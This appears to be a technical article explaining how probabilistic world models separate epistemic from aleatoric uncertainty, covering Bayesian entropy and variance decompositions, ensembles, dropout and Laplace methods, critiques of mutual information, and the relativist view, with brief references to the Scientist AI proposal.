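# Separating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty in probabilistic world models

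## Two kinds of uncertainty in one prediction

A probabilistic prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice, comes from noise and would remain even with complete knowledge of how the data arise. Epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge, comes from not knowing how they arise. Philosophers of probability have long used this distinction, and engineers rely on it to assess the risks of earthquakes and reactor accidents. It became a large topic in machine learning after 2016, because researchers want to know whether a model's uncertainty comes from noise or from something the model has not learned.

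Two coins illustrate the difference. One is fair. The other is a trick coin with either two heads or two tails, and the forecaster cannot inspect it and thinks the two equally likely. The right forecast of heads on the next toss is 50% for both coins. Suppose each coin is tossed once and lands heads. The forecaster now knows that the trick coin has two heads and will land heads on every later toss. The forecaster has learned nothing about the fair coin's next toss, so that forecast is still 50%. Even before the first toss, the chance of two heads in a row is 25% with the fair coin and 50% with the trick coin, because the trick coin's second toss always repeats its first.

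### Theories and their weights

A *theory* here is one complete hypothesis about how the data arise, and it gives a probability to every outcome. "This coin is fair" and "this coin has two heads" are both theories. A *world model* is the theory, or weighted set of theories, that a system uses to make predictions. The forecaster's world model of the fair coin contains a single theory, and all the uncertainty lies within that theory. The world model of the trick coin contains two theories, each with a weight of one half. Each theory makes the outcome certain, so all the uncertainty is about which theory is true.

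Most real cases are mixtures. Suppose a stranger draws a coin from a bag in which half the coins are fair, a quarter have two heads and a quarter have two tails. Those fractions are the *prior*, the probabilities of the theories before any data. The coin lands heads. The *likelihood* of each theory is the probability that it gave to this result. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and then rescales the products so that they add up to one:

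| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of heads | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Two heads | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Two tails | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the *posterior over theories*. To forecast the next toss, the forecaster averages the theories' predictions, weighted by the posterior, which gives ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾. This average is the *posterior predictive*. For a theory T, data D and outcome y, it is P(y | D) = Σ P(y | T) · P(T | D), where the sum runs over the theories.

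If ten tosses in a row land heads, the weight on "fair" falls to 1 in 513 and the forecast of heads rises to about 99.9%. A single tail at any point in the run rules out the two-headed coin and leaves only "fair", so the forecast drops to 50% and stays there. The forecast was also 50% before the first toss, but the uncertainty behind it had a different make-up then, because half the weight was on trick coins.

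Outside the bag-of-coins example, someone has to choose the prior. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose one for "Scientist AI", a system that would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Their prior falls exponentially with the number of bits needed to write a theory down, which is a version of Occam's razor. If the weight halves with each extra bit, a theory ten bits longer than a rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. They leave open which language the theories should be written in. Because no one can list all possible theories and average over them, they would train neural networks to approximate both the posterior and the posterior predictive. When they wrote, researchers had tried such methods only on short theories in narrow domains.

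### Entropy and calibration

*Entropy* measures how spread out a probability distribution is. Its formula is H = −Σ p log₂ p, and its unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a certain outcome has zero. One reason to use the logarithm comes from scoring forecasts. Suppose a forecaster receives a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The forecaster minimizes the expected penalty by stating their real beliefs, and that minimum is the entropy of those beliefs. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, use this old result to argue that the measure of uncertainty should follow from the decision at hand. With a squared-error penalty instead, the same reasoning gives the variance.

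Before any toss, the next toss has one bit of entropy for both the fair coin and the trick coin. The usual way to divide that bit between noise and ignorance requires each theory's prediction as well as the average of those predictions.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Calibration is therefore a property of a series of forecasts, not of a single one. It also doesn't show whether a forecaster's uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. Suppose there are a thousand fair coins and a thousand trick coins, of which about half have two heads and half have two tails. A forecaster who gives every coin a 50% chance of heads will be calibrated on both groups. A colleague who has seen both faces of each trick coin, and so gives each one a 0% or 100% chance of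 heads, will also be calibrated, despite knowing far more about those coins.

### Why one probability is not enough

Different sets of theories can average to the same forecast. A 50% forecast of heads may come from one theory that puts heads at 50%, from two equally weighted theories at 0% and 100%, or from two at 40% and 60%. To tell these apart, a user needs more information from the system, such as the weights on its theories or a joint forecast for several tosses.

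Suppose a hospital asks a question-answering system for the chance that a new drug will cause a severe reaction in a patient, and the answer is 30%. This might mean that three patients in ten react, for reasons nobody can measure, in which case about 300 of a thousand treated patients will react. It could also mean that the system gives a 30% probability to a theory that every patient reacts and 70% to a theory that none does. The expected number of reactions is still 300, but the actual number will be either a thousand or zero, and treating one patient under close supervision would show which. A doctor who sees only the 30% cannot tell whether to look for more evidence before using the drug.

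The Scientist AI proposal centres on cases where two explanations fit the data equally well but only one predicts that an action is harmful. Ordinary training may settle on either explanation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want the system to average over both, so that its answer reflects the possible harm. Averaging does not require separating noise from ignorance, but separating them would give a reason for the predicted probability and a hint about whether investigating would help. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, an organisation to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported that by July 2026 LawZero had a formal safety case for a non-agentic AI that would monitor other models and block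 them. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

### History of the terms

The two meanings are about as old as the mathematics of probability. In *The Emergence of Probability* (1975), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued that the modern concept appeared around 1660 and from the start concerned both degrees of belief and devices, such as dice, that produce stable long-run frequencies. His chapter *Duality* (2006, in the second edition) collects the evidence for the date. Christiaan Huygens wrote the first published textbook of probability in 1657. In 1662, the *Port Royal Logic* gave the first numerical measurements of something called "probability", and the London merchant John Graunt drew statistical inferences from records of deaths.

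Hacking traced the double meaning to the Renaissance, when a "probable" opinion was one that an authority approved. Physicians and alchemists came to treat natural signs as a kind of testimony, and they could judge a sign by how often it proved right, so "probable" came to cover both approval and frequency. The historian Daston (2007) reports the main objection in *The History of Emergences*. Daniel Garber and Sandy Zabell found the same idea of evidence centuries earlier, in ancient works on rhetoric and divination. Hacking later acknowledged the force of this objection, which damages his dating more than his claim about the double meaning. The double meaning is easy to confirm from any weather forecast. Daston lists four readings of "a 70 percent chance of rain": the forecasters' degree of certainty, the share of similar past days on which it rained, the share of the period during which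 it will rain, and the share of well-informed meteorologists who expect rain.

*Two faces of probability*, from Understanding Uncertainty, retells a puzzle from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace in which the answer depends on what probability means. Someone hands over a coin and says that it is biased, but not which way. The probability of heads is one half if it means a degree of belief, but if it means a property of the coin, it could be almost any value except one half. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter makes a related point by tossing a coin, peeking at it and covering it up. After some hesitation, most people still say the probability of heads is 50%, although no randomness remains and they are uncertain only because they haven't seen the result.

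Engineers needed the distinction for practical reasons. By 1981 the risk analysts Stan Kaplan and John Garrick were using the term "state-of-knowledge" distribution for a probability distribution over the unknown quantities in a risk model. In 1997 a committee advising the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on earthquake hazards chose the words "aleatory" and "epistemic" because the alternatives had several meanings. Some analysts, for example, had called the epistemic part simply "uncertainty". The committee's report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, by Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, illustrates the distinction with a thought experiment. If analysts had thousands of years of earthquake records for a site, their epistemic uncertainty would shrink almost to nothing, but the strongest shaking next year would still be a matter of chance.

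The same report gives an example with two theories about the rate of a random event, either one in a hundred years (probability 0.4) or one in a thousand years (probability 0.6). The chance of no event in a century is 37% at the higher rate and 90% at the lower one. Weighting these by the theories' probabilities gives a posterior predictive probability of 69%. A century without an event would lower the probability of the higher rate from 40% to 21%. Budnitz and colleagues warn against giving a decision-maker only the average when epistemic uncertainty is large, because an unlikely but very high value can dominate the average.

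They also conceded that the border between the two kinds is "somewhat arbitrary", and that leading theorists such as Bruno de Finetti recognised only one kind, lack of knowledge. The panel that reviewed their work for the US National Research Council went further in the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*. It observed that an analyst who replaces a simple random model of earthquakes with a detailed map of poorly known faults will report much more epistemic uncertainty but nearly the same average hazard. It added that a rational person has no reason to change a bet on a coin that has been tossed but is still covered.

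Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) built this dependence into their definitions in *Aleatory or epistemic?*. They call uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a possibility of reducing it, and aleatory if not. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) stress in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* that one kind can also occur inside the other. In their example of the wind load on a building, the wind is random, but engineers estimate the statistics of that randomness from limited records, so their model of it also has epistemic uncertainty.

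Machine learning researchers adopted the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" late. Bickford Smith and colleagues find them in work by Lawrence in 2012 and Senge and colleagues in 2014, and say they became popular with Yarin Gal's work in 2016 and two 2017 papers, including one by Alex Kendall and Gal on computer vision. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, by Kirchhof and colleagues in ICLR Blogposts, reports that by 2024 a new preprint mentioning both terms in its title or abstract appeared nearly every day. Researchers did not come to agree more on what the terms meant as the number of papers grew. They have defined epistemic uncertainty in terms of training data density, information and variance, and these definitions can give different answers for the same model.

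### Five views of the split

Definitions of epistemic uncertainty can conflict even for a trick coin. Kirchhof and colleagues consider a learner that has narrowed its theories of the coin to "always heads" and "always tails". Its epistemic uncertainty is at its greatest if defined as disagreement among the remaining theories, but close to zero if defined as the number of theories remaining, because the learner has ruled out almost all of them.

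There are five competing views on how to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The *Bayesian view* equates epistemic uncertainty with disagreement among theories, weighted by the posterior, and aleatoric uncertainty with the noise within each theory. On the *relativist view*, the coin itself doesn't determine the split, because a physicist who could measure the speed and angle of a toss might treat even the fair coin as a case of ignorance. Defenders of the *reducibility view* count uncertainty as epistemic if more data would remove it, as it would all the uncertainty about the trick coin. The *error view* ignores the forecaster's beliefs and compares the forecast with the best possible one. Under the logarithmic penalty, the penalty for a forecast of 50% is one bit higher than for the best forecast if the coin is the trick coin, and the same if it is the fair one. Defenders of the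 *imprecise-probability view* challenge the equal weights on two heads and two tails. They argue that somebody with no idea which coin the shop sent should keep both theories without weights and say only that the chance of heads is somewhere between 0 and 1.

These views differ on whether more data always reduces epistemic uncertainty. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which the standard Bayesian measure classes all the uncertainty as epistemic, although no amount of training data reduces it. The views also differ on what to do when every theory under consideration is false. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) puts doubt of this kind in a third category, "ontological" uncertainty. Experiments are needed to settle other disputes, over whether groups of separately trained neural networks, networks with a probability distribution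 over their weights, or language models can estimate the split at all, and whether the two estimates they produce measure different things. There are also practical questions, partly belonging to decision theory, about when the split should change what someone does and whether a system that keeps a probability distribution over theories gives safer answers about harm.

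## The Bayesian view: disagreement among theories and noise within each

On the Bayesian view, a forecaster who has put weights on several theories needs nothing more to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the weighted average of the noise within each theory, and the epistemic part is the rest of the averaged forecast's uncertainty. A weighted set of theories is a *second-order distribution*, a probability distribution over probability distributions. According to *probly* (2026), this way of dividing its uncertainty is still standard.

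The algebra comes from information theory and is much older than its use in machine learning. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) credits the algebra's popularity to Yarin Gal's 2016 work, while *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Stefan Depeweg. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues derived one version for entropy and another for variance in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017). Kendall and Gal applied the variance version to images in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017).

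### Dividing the entropy

Theory T has posterior weight w(T) and assigns probability p(y | T) to outcome y. The posterior predictive is p̄, and total uncertainty is its entropy, −Σ p̄(y) log₂ p̄(y).

Now replace the p̄(y) in front of the logarithm with the weighted sum Σ w(T) · p(y | T). The result is an average, over the theories, of −Σ p(y | T) log₂ p̄(y). This is the expected logarithmic penalty for a forecaster who states p̄ when T is true. That penalty has two parts: the entropy of T's own prediction, which even a forecaster who knew T would have to pay, and a surcharge for stating p̄ in place of T's prediction. The surcharge is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, KL = Σ p(y | T) log₂ [p(y | T) / p̄(y)]. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Averaging over the theories gives

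total entropy = expected entropy within theories + expected surcharge.

The aleatoric part is the entropy of each theory's predictions, averaged over the theories. The epistemic part is the expected extra log loss from not knowing which theory is correct, which equals the *mutual information* between the outcome and the theory.

Suppose one theory gives a 0.9 probability of rain tomorrow, another gives 0.3, and the two have equal weight:

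| | Probability of rain | Entropy (bits) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 0.9 | 0.469 | 0.09 |
| Theory B | 0.3 | 0.881 | 0.21 |
| Average within theories (aleatoric) | | 0.675 | 0.15 |
| Posterior predictive (total) | 0.6 | 0.971 | 0.24 |
| Difference (epistemic) | | 0.296 | 0.09 |

Averaging the extra bits under each theory gives the same answer as the subtraction. They come to 0.326 bits if theory A is true and 0.265 if theory B is, for an average of 0.296.

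Mutual information is symmetric, so 0.296 bits is also the amount we expect to learn about the theories from tomorrow's weather. Bayes' rule moves the weights from 50–50 to 75–25 in favour of A if it rains, and to 12.5–87.5 in favour of B if it stays dry. The entropy of the weights starts at one bit and falls to 0.811 bits with rain or 0.544 without. Rain has a probability of 0.6, so the expected entropy afterwards is 0.704 bits, a drop of 0.296.

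The variance column follows the *law of total variance*: total variance = average variance within theories + variance of the theories' means. We can derive it by writing the difference between an outcome and the overall mean as the outcome's difference from its theory's mean plus that mean's difference from the overall mean. Squaring this sum and averaging gives the law's two terms, because the cross term averages to zero within each theory. An outcome that is either 0 or 1 has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.09 and 0.21 for the two theories and 0.24 for the average forecast. Each theory's prediction is 0.3 from the mean of the two, so the variance between theories is 0.3² = 0.09.

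Alamri and colleagues show that both versions are instances of one identity, which holds when the penalty is *strictly proper*, meaning that a forecaster minimizes its expected value only by stating their real beliefs. The lowest expected penalty for the averaged forecast equals the average of the lowest expected penalties within the theories, plus a measure of how far the theories' forecasts lie from their average. The logarithmic penalty yields entropy and mutual information, and the squared-error penalty yields the two variances.

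### The case for the Bayesian view

This approach is attractive mainly because it needs no new principle. Once the forecaster has theories and weights, the probability calculus and a choice of penalty determine both parts, which add up exactly to the total. The epistemic part is zero if there is only one theory or if all the theories agree about the case. It is also the amount by which the expected penalty would fall if the forecaster learned which theory was true. For tomorrow's forecast, the expected logarithmic penalty would fall from 0.971 to 0.675 bits.

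Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is useful in *active learning*, where a system chooses which data to collect next. Depeweg and colleagues point out that the learner would learn most about its theories by observing the outcome of the input with the highest mutual information. Total entropy is a worse guide because it can lead the learner to choose inputs whose outcomes are merely noisy.

They tested this on three small problems. In one, the noise varied with the input, and the 750 data points lay in three clusters with little between them. The epistemic estimate was highest in the gaps, but the gaps did not stand out in the total uncertainty. In another, a simulated agent moved on a square board and jumped back to the bottom edge whenever it passed the top. Here the epistemic estimate depended on more than the amount of nearby data. Data were scarcest in the bottom right corner, but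 the estimate was highest in the top right, because the jump makes the top harder to learn.

After 150 rounds of data collection, choosing points by mutual information gave better predictions than choosing them by total entropy on two of the problems. The test log-likelihood (higher is better) was −1.79 against −1.92 on the problem with varying noise, and 1.18 against 0.57 on the board. On the third problem the two methods performed about equally, because total and epistemic uncertainty rose in the same places. These were toy problems with small networks, but they show that separating the two kinds of uncertainty can improve data collection, as expected in theory, when the approximation to the posterior is good.

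### How neural networks supply the theories

For a neural network, one setting of all its weights counts as one theory. (A network's weights are the adjustable numbers inside it, unrelated to the weights on theories.) A network may have millions of weights, so nobody can compute the posterior over every setting. Researchers instead draw a sample of networks, run the same input through each, and average the predictions. The entropy of this average prediction gives the total uncertainty. The average of the networks' separate entropies is the aleatoric estimate, and the difference is the epistemic one. Methods differ in how they obtain the sample.

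The simplest method is a **deep ensemble**, a set of networks trained separately. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends five networks. Each starts from different random weights and sees all the training data in a different random order. Giving each network its own random resample of the data made the results worse, perhaps because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points.

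An image classifier already outputs a probability for each class. To predict a number, each network in the ensemble outputs a mean μ and a noise variance σ², and training minimizes ½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ². Raising σ² shrinks the second term but increases the first. The loss is therefore lowest when σ² matches the network's typical squared error on similar inputs, so training needs no noise labels. At prediction time, the average of the σ² values is the aleatoric part and the variance of the μ values is the epistemic part. If two networks forecast 18 and 22 degrees, each with a noise variance of 1, the combined forecast is 20 degrees with a variance of 1 + 4 = 5.

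Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as an alternative to Bayesian methods, and the procedure does not ensure that the networks are a fair sample from a posterior. People who interpret the results as Bayesian treat the networks as equally weighted theories.

**Monte Carlo dropout.** *Dropout* is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network at each step to reduce overfitting. Engineers normally turn it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on and run each input through the network many times. Each pass uses a different random set of units, so it amounts to a different network.

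"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) justifies the method using a many-layered version of a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model that puts a probability distribution on functions. The paper approximates the model's posterior with a simple family of distributions in which randomly chosen columns of the weight matrices are set to zero. Finding the family member closest to the posterior turns out to mean minimizing the usual dropout training loss, so on this interpretation anyone who has trained a network with dropout already has an approximate posterior. In one illustration, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and tested a prediction far outside the data. The network gave an absurd value with no indication of uncertainty when dropout was off. Turning dropout on did not make the prediction sensible,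 but the values varied widely across repeated passes through the network.

Gal and Ghahramani used a single noise level for all inputs. Kendall and Gal combined dropout with a noise level predicted for each input, so that one network could estimate both kinds of uncertainty. They trained it to estimate distances in photographs, using a quarter, half and then all of a set of 400 training images. The epistemic variance on test images fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatoric variance barely changed (0.506, 0.521 and 0.485). When they tested the network trained on the full set on indoor scenes from a different data set, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatoric variance was 0.461. A method that separates ignorance from noise should produce this pattern. The repeated dropout passes slowed prediction, and for some network designs 50 passes took 50 times as long as one.

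In **variational inference**, the network stores a mean and a spread for each weight instead of a single number. To train it, Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, 2015) draw a random number for each weight, multiply it by that weight's spread and add the mean, which produces one concrete network. They then compute a loss with two terms, one for fitting the data badly and one for moving the distribution of weights away from the prior, and adjust the means and spreads to lower it. They repeat this cycle throughout training. Afterward, the same kind of draw produces as many networks as the user wants. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to these methods, notes that the network needs twice as many parameters as an ordinary one. More seriously, the usual version treats the weights as independent and describes only one region of good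 settings, although the posterior may have many.

**The Laplace approximation** starts from a network that is already trained. *laplax* (2025), a paper on software for the method, credits it to David MacKay's 1992 work. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the usual training loss is, up to a constant, the negative log of the posterior. Training therefore finds a peak of the posterior. The method approximates the posterior around that peak with a bell curve whose width depends on the curvature of the loss. The curve is narrow if a small change to a weight raises the loss steeply, because the data then constrain that weight tightly, and wide if the loss hardly changes. With a single weight, the variance is one divided by the second derivative of the loss, so a second derivative of 4 gives a variance of 0.25.

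The second derivatives form a table with a row and a column for every weight, which is too large to store for a modern network. Users therefore simplify the table or apply the method only to the last layer. The method is attractive because it works on a pretrained network without retraining.

**Hamiltonian Monte Carlo** is the most faithful method and the least practical. It treats each setting of the weights as a location in a landscape where lower ground means higher posterior probability. The algorithm gives a particle a random push, simulates its slide in many small steps, then accepts or rejects the stopping point in a way that corrects for errors in the simulation. Repeated for long enough, this yields samples from the true posterior. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to fairly small image and text networks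 using 512 of Google's machine-learning chips. A single sample can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. The paper offered the results as a reference for judging cheaper methods. By this measure, deep ensembles came closer to the true posterior's predictions than standard variational inference did.

A neural network's estimate of epistemic uncertainty depends on the approximation method as well as the data, so the choice of method affects more than the amount of computation. When Depeweg and colleagues repeated their tests with several methods, their preferred one divided the uncertainty much as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did, but standard variational inference did not.

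### Explanations in place of network weights

Bengio and colleagues observe that most work combining Bayesian statistics with deep learning has tried to put a distribution over network weights. In their Scientist AI, the theories would instead be explanations, which are statements about what causes what. A single neural network would generate these explanations, and the posterior would be over them. Their prior favours short descriptions, which makes more sense for explanations than for weights because a causal hypothesis has a length in some language and a reader can judge whether it is plausible, whereas a list of a million weights means little to anyone.

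They propose sampling the explanations with *generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet builds a theory piece by piece, as a writer builds a sentence word by word. Training adjusts the probability of each choice until the chance of producing a complete theory is proportional to its prior times its likelihood. This avoids the hardest part of Bayes' rule, adding up prior times likelihood over every possible theory. If three theories have products in the ratio 4 : 4 : 2, a perfectly trained GFlowNet produces them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. A system trained to find the highest product would settle on one of the first two.

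A second network, which approximates the posterior predictive, could learn largely from data simulated with the sampled theories, so real observations would be needed mainly to identify good theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing well takes a large network. A program that encodes the rules can generate as many practice games as needed.

Their main argument for keeping many explanations concerns *maximum likelihood*, the usual training method, which picks the model that makes the observed data most probable. If several explanations fit equally well, the training objective gives the same score whether the system spreads belief over all of them or puts it all on one. Suppose the two rain theories had fitted past weather equally well. A system trained by maximum likelihood might output 0.9 or 0.3, depending on accidents of training, and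 neither answer would show that the other theory existed. A Bayesian system would average the two and output 0.6.

More data does not always remove the ambiguity. Bengio points out in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that different causal theories can fit even an infinite amount of observational data. For example, hospital records might show that patients who take a sedative sleep badly. The drug might disturb their sleep, or doctors might prescribe it to people who already sleep badly. Both theories can match the records perfectly, but they predict different outcomes if a patient stops taking the drug.

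The argument shows that ordinary training can produce this kind of overconfidence, but not that it always does. A deep ensemble also keeps several explanations if its networks happen to settle on different ones, and Bengio and colleagues grant that some variants of the usual objectives, which reward a learner for spreading its belief, do the same. The Bayesian objective adds a definite target, since in principle it has a single best solution, in which every plausible theory gets its proper share of belief.

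Training may not reach that solution. Bengio considers missing theories the most dangerous kind of error. If the sampler never finds the theory that predicts 0.3, the system forecasts 0.9 and reports no epistemic uncertainty. Drawing more samples does not reveal the missing theory, because the system almost never generates a theory to which it gives a tiny probability. Bengio suggests searching more widely during training and ensuring that the system considers every theory in the scientific literature. It would then miss only theories that humans have also missed.

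The case for the Scientist AI version therefore rests on the mathematics of the ideal posterior. When Bengio and colleagues wrote, researchers had tried such sampling on short, narrow theories, which needed only networks far smaller than those of the leading AI systems. It was still unknown how closely a large network could approximate the posterior.

### Is disagreement the same as ignorance?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), the best-known critics of the entropy version, accept that the decomposition is mathematically correct but dispute whether its terms should be called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, they list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and argue that mutual information lacks several of them.

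Their main example is a coin of unknown bias. Someone who knows nothing about it might treat every chance of heads between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The next toss then has one bit of entropy, of which the formula classes 0.72 as aleatoric and only 0.28 as epistemic. For the trick coin, the formula classes the whole bit as epistemic, although its owner has ruled out every chance of heads except 0 and 1. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between theories rather than ignorance.

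This description is fair, but part of the oddity comes from looking at only one toss, which reveals everything about the trick coin and little about the coin of unknown bias. Seven tosses yield an expected 1.03 bits of information about the unknown bias, and more tosses yield more, while the trick coin never yields more than one bit. To measure ignorance of the coin itself, and not just of its next toss, a user can apply the same formula to a series of tosses.

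Another complaint is that mutual information changes when all the theories shift by the same amount. Wimmer and colleagues compare a chance of heads spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 with one spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85. The ranges are equally wide, but mutual information is higher for the second. The paper gives 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the correct values are 0.039 and 0.043. The effect is larger near certainty. Two theories at 1% and 11% have about five times the mutual information of two theories at 45% and 55%. Whether this is a defect depends on the use. To an insurer, the difference between a 1% and an 11% risk matters far more than the difference between 45% and 55%.

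They wrongly state that mutual information can fail to rise when the theories spread further apart around the same average. It always rises, because the averaged forecast, and so the total entropy, stays the same, while the theories' forecasts become more certain on average, which lowers their expected entropy. Their example changes the average as well as the spread, and mutual information rises even there. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the claim. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), by contrast, shows that a close approximation to mutual information, built from the variance of each class's probability, always rises with spread.

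Two of the properties that Wimmer and colleagues want also conflict, so no measure can have both. The first is that epistemic uncertainty is greatest when every chance of heads is equally likely. The second, from the strict version of their list, is that it increases whenever theories spread out around the same average. Pushing each possible chance of heads out to 0 or 1, while keeping the average the same, turns the coin of unknown bias into the trick coin. A measure with the second property must therefore assign more epistemic uncertainty to the trick coin than to the coin of unknown bias, which violates the first.

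Wimmer and colleagues' criticism of the aleatoric part is harder to answer. In the rain example, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty is 0.675 bits, but the true noise is 0.469 bits if theory A is right and 0.881 if theory B is. The estimate is an average over the forecaster's beliefs, so it is wrong whichever theory is true. It becomes reliable only as the epistemic uncertainty disappears. They also question whether the two parts should add up to the total. Before a learner has seen any data, they argue, both total and epistemic uncertainty should be at their maximum. If the two share a scale, subtracting one from the other gives an aleatoric estimate of zero, however noisy the process is. They suggest treating the difference as a lower bound on the noise.

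Their experiments used ensembles of ten networks and Laplace approximations on image data. As the training set grew, the aleatoric estimate should have stayed flat or approached its final value from below, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. When they shrank images of handwritten digits to 3×3 pixels, the ensemble's accuracy fell sharply and its aleatoric estimate rose, but its epistemic estimate remained very low. The results show that estimates computed in practice can be misleading, but not how much of the problem comes from using mutual information, because a sample of ten similar networks would understate disagreement on any measure.

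Researchers have proposed several replacements. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and measures uncertainty with variances. This removes the sensitivity to shifts, since two equally wide ranges have equal variance. The complaint about ignorance remains, because only a third of the variance is epistemic for the coin of unknown bias, while all of it is for the trick coin. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) measures the size of the smallest region that holds a given share of the probability. Its measures satisfy only a weak version of a revised list of properties, which lets uncertainty stay the same when theories spread out. Wimmer and colleagues also raise the possibility of giving up second-order probabilities, because an even spread over all biases looks the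 same whether the forecaster knows nothing or knows that a factory makes coins of every bias in equal numbers.

Alamri and colleagues derive measures of uncertainty from the loss assigned to a wrong forecast, as Bickford Smith and colleagues do, and reject the search for the right list of properties. This explains why entropy and variance respond differently to a shift, and it means neither is the correct measure in general. Their full decomposition also has a term for the distance between the model and reality. Nobody can calculate that term from the theories and their weights, so a forecaster whose theories all agree may have no epistemic uncertainty on the Bayesian measure and still be badly wrong.

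## The relativist view: what counts as noise depends on the model

The Bayesian calculation begins with a set of theories and takes their variables as given. On the relativist view, the choice of variables determines what counts as noise, and no uncertainty is aleatoric in itself. The engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen hold that "epistemic" and "aleatoric" have a clear meaning only within a particular model. Two analysts with different models of the same bridge can therefore both be right when they label the same uncertainty differently.

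Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, make the same argument about learning from data. They argue that the split depends on the inputs, the possible outputs, the theories under consideration and the process that generates the data. In their example, two classes of objects overlap when a learner has only one measurement of each object. Even the best theory can only give probabilities in the overlap, so the uncertainty there is aleatoric. A second measurement may separate the classes completely, which would remove that uncertainty.

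### A lamp with two switches

Suppose a hallway lamp has a switch at each end and is on whenever the two switches point the same way. People at the far end flip their switch unpredictably and leave it up half the time. An observer who records only the near switch and the lamp will find the lamp on half the time, whichever way the near switch points. More records of the same kind will not improve the 50% forecast. Under the observer's best theory, the lamp behaves like a fair coin and has one bit of aleatoric uncertainty.

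The observer then starts recording the far switch too, and considers every rule by which the two positions could determine the lamp. The old records exclude any rule that keeps the lamp always on or always off for one position of the near switch. So for each near position, the lamp must be on with the far switch up and off with it down, or the reverse, which leaves 2 × 2 = 4 rules. For any pair of positions, two of these rules turn the lamp on and two turn it off, so with equal weights the forecast is still 50%. But each rule makes the outcome certain, so the whole bit of uncertainty is now epistemic. One observation with the near switch up and another with it down will identify the correct rule.

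| What the observer has | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of the near switch only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Both switches, rule unknown | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both switches, after two observations | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lamp worked the same way throughout. Hüllermeier and Waegeman expect that a richer description will generally lower aleatoric uncertainty and raise epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. With twenty switches and no assumptions about the wiring, the observer would have to see about a million combinations.

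The split can also change when the set of theories grows but the variables stay the same. In another of Hüllermeier and Waegeman's examples, a learner assumes that all positive cases lie inside a rectangle with horizontal and vertical sides. Every such rectangle that fits the data contains a certain new point, so the learner is sure that the point is positive. If the learner also allows tilted rectangles, some that fit the same data exclude the point, so the learner becomes uncertain.

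Kirchhof and colleagues, in ICLR Blogposts, adapt an argument by Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen to a chatbot that can ask its user questions. However well the chatbot is trained, the conversation so far may not determine the right answer, which suggests the uncertainty is aleatoric. But another question might settle the matter, which suggests it is epistemic. On Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's account, the uncertainty is epistemic while the chatbot is going to ask more questions, aleatoric once it stops, and epistemic again if it has a new question to ask. The modeler then uses the label to tell others which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

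### Earthquakes and the ergodic assumption

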